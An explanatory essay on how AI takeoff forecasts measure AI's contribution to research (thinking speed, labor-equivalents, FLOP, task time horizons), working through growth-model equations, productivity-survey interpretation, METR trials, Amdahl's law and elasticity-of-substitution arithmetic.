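# Units in AI takeoff arguments: speed multiples, labor hours, FLOP and task time horizons

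## What takeoff arguments claim and what they count

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from partly automating research and work to far exceeding human ability. The term also refers to the speed of this change. Most arguments about takeoff rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and the better systems help more. Forecasters express how much AI contributes as the number of times faster it thinks than a person, the number of workers or hours of labor it replaces, the computation it uses, or the length of the tasks it can finish, measured in human working time. These measures can imply very different paces of progress for the same lab.

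### One lab in four units

A lab might employ 2,000 human researchers and run 4,000 copies of an AI model, each of which thinks 50 times faster than a person. A reader who is told only the speed will work out that the AIs do a year of thinking in about a week, and may expect a year of progress every week. If the same reader is instead told that the AIs do the work of 200,000 staff (4,000 copies times 50), they will compare that with the 2,000 humans and expect progress to go 100 times faster.

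The lab's engineers may prefer to describe the load on their chips in FLOP (floating-point operations), the basic arithmetic steps they use to measure computation. Suppose that one person's work takes 10^16 FLOP per second. The AI workforce then needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. That number alone doesn't show a pace, so a listener will ask how fast it is growing. If it tripled over the past year, the lab looks ordinary, because compute is tripling every year according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

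Finally, testers may report that the AIs can finish tasks that take a skilled person a week. The speedup is then limited by the longer projects that the AIs cannot finish. If those projects make up a fifth of all research hours, and people must still do them at the old pace, research can go at most five times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Depending on the unit used, the estimated speedup from the same AIs is 50, 100, at most 5, or none at all.

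Published forecasts mix these units. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding AI, equivalent in the scenario to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. That amounts to 1.5 million top coders, but the company's algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* combines three units in one claim: about a million copies, at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of a company's computing resources. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a line quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expects perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", and soon afterwards more than ten times human speed. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that replaces one human worker, or one hour of that worker's labor. It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed multiplies the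 total or describes the same total as fewer, faster copies.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Takeoff forecasts also cover different periods. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the change and could make it within a year. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI, where Davidson's period ends, to AI far beyond that level. Davidson's simulations gave a median of about three years for the first period, and his best guess for the second was less than a year.

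AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a third convention. It measures takeoff from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance that this takes under three years. That doesn't imply agreement with Davidson's median, because an AI that does all of a lab's coding may do far less or far more than a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

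The older labels "slow" and "fast" takeoff add to the confusion. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, they describe whether progress is gradual or makes a sudden jump, so a "slow" takeoff can still be over in a few years.

### The loop as an equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, diagram the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable. More capable AI, together with human researchers, then finds algorithmic improvements faster, and these add up to better algorithms. Weak versions of this loop already exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own work, describes how staff pasted short snippets of code from chatbots in 2023 and had agents writing entire files by 2026.

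Two runs of Davidson's model with the same best-guess inputs show how much the loop matters to a forecast. Takeoff lasts about 12 years with human investment alone, and about 5 years when the AIs also help with research and the wider economy.

Most formal treatments build on a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes its central equation, the law of motion for technology, as

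Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology. It has no natural unit, so each author chooses how to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. Training a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019, so by this measure A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ȧ is the amount A gains per unit of time. R is research effort, a single number that combines everything the lab puts into research at a given moment. The constant δ sets the scale.

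The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. It is at most 1, and it says how much progress speeds up when a lab adds research effort at the same time. With λ at 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. With λ at 0.5, it gives only 1.41 times as much, since people working side by side duplicate one another's findings or wait for one another's results. (Estimates of λ vary, and arguments from numbers of workers depend heavily on them.)

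The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δR^λ A^(−β). When β is 1, each doubling of the technology level halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain. If β is 1 and λ is 0.5, the lab must quadruple its effort at each doubling to keep the growth rate constant. Tadepalli names some of the easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, including removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, a discovery that a lab can make only once.

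Other papers write the same equation differently. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ for 1−β, so φ < 1 is the same condition as β > 0. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the growth-rate version, with A raised to the power −β.

The equation becomes a feedback loop once R includes AI labor, because the supply of AI labor depends on A. Whitfill and Wu multiply the physical compute available for running models by A, the efficiency of the algorithms, to get effective compute. They then divide this by the compute that one AI researcher needs to get the number of AI researchers. Doubling A therefore doubles the number of AI researchers without any new chips. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on whether this extra labor outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

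A sample calculation by Davidson, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, converts FLOP into a rate of AI software progress. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. The calculation assumes that by the time AI can do all of this work, ideas are a hundred times harder to find, so a doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. It also assumes that training the AI takes 10^32 FLOP, measured in 2020-software equivalents, over four months. A tenth of that computing capacity can then run about 100 million AI researchers at 10^16 FLOP per second each. They would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson puts the first doubling at about a month.

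The final division is valid only if λ equals 1. By this point, the original 20,000 people would need 200 years for a doubling, and there are 5,000 times as many AIs. If λ is 1, the AIs work 5,000 times faster and the doubling takes two weeks. If λ is 0.5, they work about 71 times faster and it takes nearly three years. Davidson's full model includes a parallelization penalty, but the short version, which is easier to repeat, leaves it out.

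Tadepalli's more basic objection is to R itself. Measuring research effort with a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, and the same doubt applies to large numbers of copies of a mediocre AI.

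### Elasticities and production functions

Both exponents in the law of motion are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. When the output is a power of the input, the elasticity is the exponent, so the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort is λ. If λ = 0.5, 1% more effort gives about 0.5% more progress.

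R itself has several ingredients, chiefly labor and experiment compute, the computation that a lab spends on research experiments as distinct from final training runs and from running finished models. Economists describe how ingredients combine with a production function. The simplest in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = X^a Z^(1−a)

Y is output, X and Z are the inputs, and a is the weight of X, between 0 and 1. Kwa applies this function to the time of researchers at Anthropic, where contributors in the second quarter of 2026 merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI sped up nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2.83. This assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, which Kwa doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more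 productive* uses the same function for labor and experiment compute, with tentative weights of 0.55 and 0.45. With these weights, staff who work four times faster with the same compute produce about 2.15 times as much research.

Cobb-Douglas has a built-in answer to the question of how well one input can stand in for another. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, leaves that open:

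Y = [aX^ρ + (1−a)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The new number, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. Left and right shoes have a σ of 0 because more left shoes are useless without right ones, so the scarcer input limits output. Butter and margarine have a high σ. At σ = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table below gives the output when the inputs have equal weight, one grows 8-fold or 100-fold, and the other stays at 1.

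| σ | One input × 8 | One input × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.66 | 30.25 |

Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 roughly doubles the calculated output when one input grows 8-fold, and multiplies it by 15 when that input grows 100-fold. At σ = 0.5, even an infinite supply of that input could at most double output. Takeoff arguments usually concern very large increases in labor with much smaller increases in compute. σ matters most in that range, and nobody has observed it there. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to data on four AI labs. One version gave a σ of 2.58 and the other gave roughly zero.

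The figures in the table also depend on the second input staying fixed, but people can often shift their effort. Kwa calculates how researchers would divide their time at σ = 0.5 if they spent their hours where they helped most. They would cut coding from half of their time to 17% and spend the rest on everything else. To still produce eight times as much code, they would have to code about 23 times faster. Total output would then rise 2.75-fold, instead of the 1.78-fold in the table.

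### What each unit fixes

Anyone who infers a pace of progress directly from one of the four units is assuming part of the law of motion without saying so.

| Unit | What the forecaster counts | What the forecaster leaves out | Term fixed without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | How many times faster an AI thinks than a person | Number of copies; quality of thought; time spent waiting for experiments | The make-up of R: thought gets all of the weight, experiment compute none |
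| Workers or labor hours | Human-equivalents of AI work, added together | Whether the work divides among many hands; whether many weak workers equal a strong one | λ, at 1 |
| FLOP | Arithmetic steps available for training or running AI | How much useful thought a step buys; how the lab splits its chips among uses | The exchange rate between compute and R, often with A frozen at one date |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% | Number of copies; speed; cost; work unlike the test tasks | The growth rate of A, at its past value |

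A careful count of digital workers applies only to some tasks. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts OpenAI's hardware into human-equivalents only for tasks that AIs can already perform. Applying such a count to all of AI research requires a further claim about the remaining tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks time horizons for publicly available AI systems. Unlike speed, workers and FLOP, which describe what goes into research, a time horizon describes the AI that research produces. A forecaster can therefore extend the past trend in horizons without using R, λ or β. AI Futures Project points out that a plain extrapolation does not account for AI speeding up research, or for slower growth in compute and staff. Tadepalli includes the horizon in the equation by assuming that an AI can do every research task shorter than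 its horizon and none that is longer, which converts the horizon into a share of research that AI can do.

### The order of steps

An argument in any of these units can go through the same five steps. Their order matters because each step uses the previous step's result, and a mistake about what someone counted carries through all the later arithmetic.

1. Establish what the speaker counted. "Four times as productive" may mean that AI is worth as much as having all staff work four times faster at everything. It may also mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is worth much less if people took on some of those tasks only because AI made them cheap.
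2. Find the term that the unit fixes, and ask whether the value is believable. For a count of workers this is mainly λ, and for thinking speed the time that experiments take.
3. Convert the figure into an AI progress multiplier: how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help. This takes a production function for labor and experiment compute, and an allowance for the progress that comes from larger training runs and owes nothing to research.
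4. Test whether the progress would feed itself. A lab that moves twice as fast this year can still slow down later, if ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of AI labor grows.
5. Compare the result with measured capabilities. If AI help has doubled the pace of progress, then unless other inputs have slowed, tests of new models should show a steeper trend than before.

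## Establishing what a reported speedup measures

In early 2026 Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with its model Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI at all, and the answers averaged about 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, responded that "productivity uplift" can mean at least four things. If the 4x had the strongest of these meanings, he would expect an automated coder in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

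### Four meanings of "4x"

Serial labor acceleration is the factor by which all staff would have to speed up everything they do, including meetings and thinking, to be as productive without AI as they are with it. Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which the number of staff would have to grow to be as productive without AI as the existing staff are with it, assuming the new staff had the same mix of skills and knew the company just as well. Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The fraction of work done by AIs could be, for example, the share of code that AI wrote.

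Imagine a team of ten people who work 400 hours a week between them, and suppose that someone reports a "4x" for this team.

If the 4x is a serial speedup, AI helps the team as much as having 1,600 working hours in the week would, without extra fatigue or new people to coordinate with.

If a 4x speedup is parallel, AI adds as much labor to a team of ten as 30 extra colleagues would. Forty people supply 1,600 hours, four times as many as ten people, but they have to divide up the work and keep one another informed. With a parallelization penalty λ of 0.5, they get only 4^0.5, or 2, times as much done, so a parallel 4x speedup is equivalent to a serial 2x speedup.

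If the reported speedup is current work acceleration, the team would have needed 1,600 hours to do last week's tasks without AI. Suppose that 1,100 of those hours would have gone on dashboards and tidying that nobody would have started unaided, and that the team would give up at most 100 hours of ordinary work to have the results. The week's output is then worth 500 + 100 = 600 hours of unaided work, so the serial figure is 1.5x.

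Finally, the share of work done by AI can suggest too large a speedup if "work" means lines of code. Suppose a team works 400 hours a week and spends half of that time coding. If AI then writes three quarters of the code, instantly and without errors, the team saves 150 hours. The same work now takes 250 hours, a speedup of 1.6x, rather than the 4x someone might infer from people being left with one quarter of the work. Time spent instructing the AI and checking its code lowers the speedup further.

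Inferring a speedup from the fraction of work done by AI is especially error-prone when that fraction is close to 1. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, while the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Dividing 1 by the fraction left to humans would wrongly turn these figures into speedups of 5x and 10x, although both describe the same workforce.

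### What Anthropic's staff reported

The 4x figure first appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic wrote, with little detail, that it had surveyed technical staff on their uplift "relative to zero AI assistance", that the answers varied widely, and that their geometric mean was on the order of 4x. It later described a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, has more on the method.

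The 4x is measured against a baseline of no AI, so it includes whatever earlier models already contributed, not just the gain from adopting Mythos Preview. The condition about projects is meant to exclude work that people took on only because AI made it easy. A respondent who applied this condition strictly and counted the whole working week would give an estimate close to serial labor acceleration.

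Probably few did. METR (2026), which describes the survey as a Slack poll, guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI and estimate how long those would take without it. Those estimates would measure current work acceleration. Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower". It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

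Greenblatt guesses that serial labor acceleration is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He has low confidence in both numbers, but thinks well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about it would put the serial figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Some of Anthropic's other observations also suggest caution. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. A tool can multiply someone's output without being able to replace them, so the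 survey result is compatible with a large speedup, but it makes it harder to believe that the model sped up everything those people do.

Neither 1.55x nor 4x is a rate of AI progress, which also depends on compute. Anthropic put its overall progress multiplier below 2.

### When AI changes which work gets done

Anthropic's account includes an example of work that would not have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a human four years. This is a very large current work acceleration, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on the problem, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

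A reader's comment under the Redwood Research post extends this objection to all four measures. Current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AIs don't account for changes in what a company does. The serial and parallel measures handle these changes better, but imperfectly. People who worked four times faster without AI would write less code and do more of their other tasks than people who worked at normal speed with AI, because writing code by hand would still be slow compared with those other tasks. The two companies would therefore produce different things, and someone has to judge which output is worth more.

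So nobody can read a serial figure directly off a time log. The figure is still meaningful, because managers make similar judgments whenever they choose between hiring engineers and buying chips. But two informed managers could give different figures for the same week.

METR tried to separate value from speed in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3x for the question about speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three questions about the value of people's work. To show how the gap can arise, METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. If this takes a tenth of the working week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, even if the website has little value.

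If Anthropic's staff were answering a question about speed, and the same ratio of value to speed applied to them, their 4x would correspond to a value gain of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. This adjustment is rough because METR used a convenience sample, about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and the survey doesn't show how staff at a leading AI company would answer.

Respondents to the value questions may also not have distinguished serial from parallel labor acceleration, a distinction that takeoff arguments need. One question, close to the serial measure, asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another, close to the parallel measure, asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies, because people lose some time when they split up work, but it found no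 clear difference. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that the answers are as precise as the question.

METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### What happened when METR measured working time

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speedup comes from a randomized trial in early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. There were 246 tasks,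 averaging two hours each. The developers recorded their own working time and usually their screens.

The participants in the experiment expected AI to cut their time per task by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts who saw a description of the experiment had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

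The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor Pro, a code editor, so the result doesn't measure how much today's far more capable agents help. It does show that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work. Because the developers named each task before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by drawing them into easy extra work, but the trial also missed any benefit from being able to take on more valuable projects.

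In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the experiment with 57 developers, including 10 from the original group. The table converts the results of both trials into speeds, where 1x means no change. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Early 2025, developers' impression afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
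| Early 2025, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, measured, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, measured, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x |

METR (2026) considers the later results unreliable and likely to understate the speedup. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, found it hard to report how long a single task had taken.

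The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR thinks that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks that developers don't choose themselves.

### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Researchers can also estimate speedups from records of work people have done with AI. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, AI reduced the time by about 80% on average, equivalent to a 5x speedup. But the conversations did not show how long people spent checking or improving the results afterwards,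 so the real savings were probably smaller.

A researcher at METR calculated the same ratio, time without AI divided by time with AI, for 5,305 transcripts from January 2026. The transcripts were from seven METR technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To estimate the time with AI, the researcher divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person had several agents running. For the time without AI, a language model read a summary of each transcript and the code changes, then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its instructions were to give no credit for failed work or for setting up agents.

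The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Running more agents may have saved more time, but it may also have produced more work of little value.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on each person's true uplift. When it checked the language model's estimates against 34 human ones, the model's were typically within a factor of two or three and usually higher. METR also compared the staff with a generic experienced engineer, but people are often faster than that at their own specialty. Some of the work would not have been done without AI. For one person, this was the equivalent of three and a half of eight completed pieces of work, and about 47% of the estimated unaided time. The method for counting time with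 AI also leaves out some work, such as ten minutes spent silently reading an agent's code.

The transcripts also don't cover the rest of the workday. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a 4x time saving and four hours in meetings with none. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speedup is 2.5x.

Even that calculation measures current work acceleration, because it counts all of the extra code as the hours it would have taken to write by hand. Suppose the researcher's job was half coding and half meetings before AI, and extra code is useless without extra meetings. Eight hours of the old job would now take one hour of coding and four of meetings, a speedup of only 1.6x. A 4x speedup on coding therefore gives an overall speedup of 1.6x or 2.5x, depending on how useful the extra code is.

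### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's figures for merged code don't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in code per contributor but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what serial speedup the eightfold rise implies.

His simplest estimate is the Cobb-Douglas figure of 8^0.5, or 2.83, with coding at half of researchers' time and no speedup elsewhere.

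The obvious objection is that Cobb-Douglas assumes a σ of 1 between code and everything else that researchers do. But Kwa finds that the answer hardly changes with other values, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. Let β be the share of time that they spent coding before AI, g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, M the increase in code output, and U the uplift. Then

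U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

We know that M is 8. For any given σ, the two equations then determine both g and U. These are some of Kwa's results with β at 0.5:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
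| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is low, extra code is worth little without more of everything else, so researchers move their time away from coding. They can still produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If σ is high, researchers put nearly all of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup can explain the extra code. In both cases, the total uplift is close to 2.8.

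This works only because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced. If we knew only that AI made each hour of coding eight times faster, the uplift would be 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2.

It also works partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of U for each unit of σ is approximately

β(1−β)[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

which is zero when M is e², about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be very close to this. If code output had risen 64-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.8 with σ at 0.5 and 12.6 with σ at 1.5. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

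The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more than σ. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis would vary it. With Cobb-Douglas, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.87, and 70% gives 4.29.

The estimate also depends on whether the new code is as good as the old. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When Kwa includes this in the model, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, and he considers three reasons it could be lower still.

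AI may use more lines of code than people do for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08. But verbosity can't easily explain the whole rise, because output per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and then more than tripled within two quarters. Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced.

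Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to visualize the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. In the model, extra code already becomes less valuable as people write more of it, so only an unexpectedly large amount of barely useful code should lower the estimate further.

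The third possibility is that people don't allocate their time rationally. The equations use researchers' decision to write code as evidence of its value. If researchers write code because working with AI agents is fun, their decision doesn't show that the code is valuable, and more code may not mean more research.

One clear reason for a higher estimate is that AI probably helps with tasks other than coding. If it makes those tasks 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5x.

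Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives more weight to the problems with the data. He says that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of 2.5^0.5, or about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. The disagreement between 1.6x and 2.5x is therefore mostly about how much of the new code is useful. Anthropic could narrow it by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding and checking how much of the code they merge contributes to their research.

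## Judging arguments stated as thinking speed

Anthropic's survey and METR's trials cover people who use AI, while forecasts of later stages of takeoff cover AIs that do the research themselves. These forecasts often describe the AIs as thinking 30 or 50 times faster than a person. Such a multiple means that every step of thought gets shorter by the same factor, including steps that have to follow one another. As with serial labor acceleration, the lab loses nothing to coordination.

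The multiple applies only to thinking, though. A three-month training run still takes three months, which is like a 12.5-year wait for researchers who think 50 times faster. A 12-hour overnight experiment is like a 25-day wait for them.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its best-known form, a "speed superintelligence" that can do what a human mind does but much faster. Bostrom's example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, is a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to it to fall for hours. The thesis would have to be in a subject like mathematics, because faster thinking would not speed up experiments that depend on physical processes such as bacterial growth.

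Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, compared such a mind with a "collective" superintelligence made up of many smaller ones. The collective has to split each task and spend effort on communication between its parts, so a comparable fast mind should do at least as well at anything. In Grace's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but ten people searching together would be only a bit faster than one. The fast person's speedup would in practice be slightly less than tenfold, because web pages would load no faster.

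### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the standard argument about such limits in 1967. If a share p of the original time gets s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/s)

In a 100-day research project, people might spend 90 days thinking and coding and 10 days waiting for experiments. AIs that work 50 times faster would do the thinking and coding in 1.8 days. With the same 10 days of waiting, the project would take 11.8 days, a speedup of about 8.5x. If the original project had instead been split evenly between work and waiting, it would take 51 days, a speedup of about 2x.

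| Share of time that speeds up (p) | Gain at 50x | Gain at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 97% | 20 | 33 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

If AIs speed up 90% of the work, doubling their speed from 50x to 100x raises the overall gain only from 8.5x to 9.2x. A challenge to a speed argument is therefore usually stronger if it questions p, the share of the work that AIs speed up, rather than s, their speed multiple.

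Timesheets are a poor guide to p. People work on something else while an experiment runs, so their hours may show no waiting even if experiments held up the project for half its duration. Researchers thinking 50 times as fast would soon run out of other work to do during the wait.

The formula also assumes that the work itself stays the same, but fast thinkers could spend some of their extra thought on running fewer and better experiments. Suppose that in the half-and-half project they think ten times as much as people would have, which takes 10 days, and this cuts the waiting by four fifths, to 10 days. The project then takes 20 days, a gain of 5x instead of 2x. AI 2027 argues similarly that an AI with excellent judgment about experiments could more than double the pace of research even if running them took half of researchers' time and got no faster.

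### The slow-corporations argument

It is hard to estimate p for a whole lab. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to avoid this problem by asking how much worse a lab would do if its researchers were slower. They imagine three companies and count their hardware in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
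|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people. These researchers get 50 years of working time in one calendar year, but the company's 10 million chips do only as much computing in that year as 200,000 chips would do in 50 years. SlowCorp is the reverse case.

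Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make algorithmic progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

Staff numbers fall 5-fold in one direction but rise 50-fold in the other, because extra people help less in an already large company. With a λ of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger, each is equivalent to changing serial speed by a factor of a little over 3. Each step therefore changes labor by as much as a serial speedup of roughly 160x would, before counting any difference in quality.

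The 50x also combines thinking speed with a factor of 3 for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination, so thinking speed alone is at most about 17x. AI 2027 defines the 30x of its "superhuman coder" differently, to mean that coding tasks take a thirtieth of the time. If those tasks include waiting, the 30x already accounts for it, and applying Amdahl's law to the same waiting counts it twice.

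### Whether the comparison works in reverse

A company can lose a lot when an input is cut and gain little when it gets more of that input. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm that would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but would hardly benefit from a hundred times as much. The elasticity of substitution, σ, makes this difference precise. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight in the CES function, compute stays fixed, and labor falls or rises 160-fold.

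| σ | SlowCorp's slowdown | AutomatedCorp's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 80x | 2x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 13x | 13x |
| 2 | 3.4x | 47x |

SlowCorp's slowdown and AutomatedCorp's speedup match only when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, SlowCorp slows drastically, but AutomatedCorp only doubles its pace. A strong intuition that SlowCorp would get very little done is therefore not in itself a reason to expect a large speedup at AutomatedCorp, and could even be a sign that σ is low.

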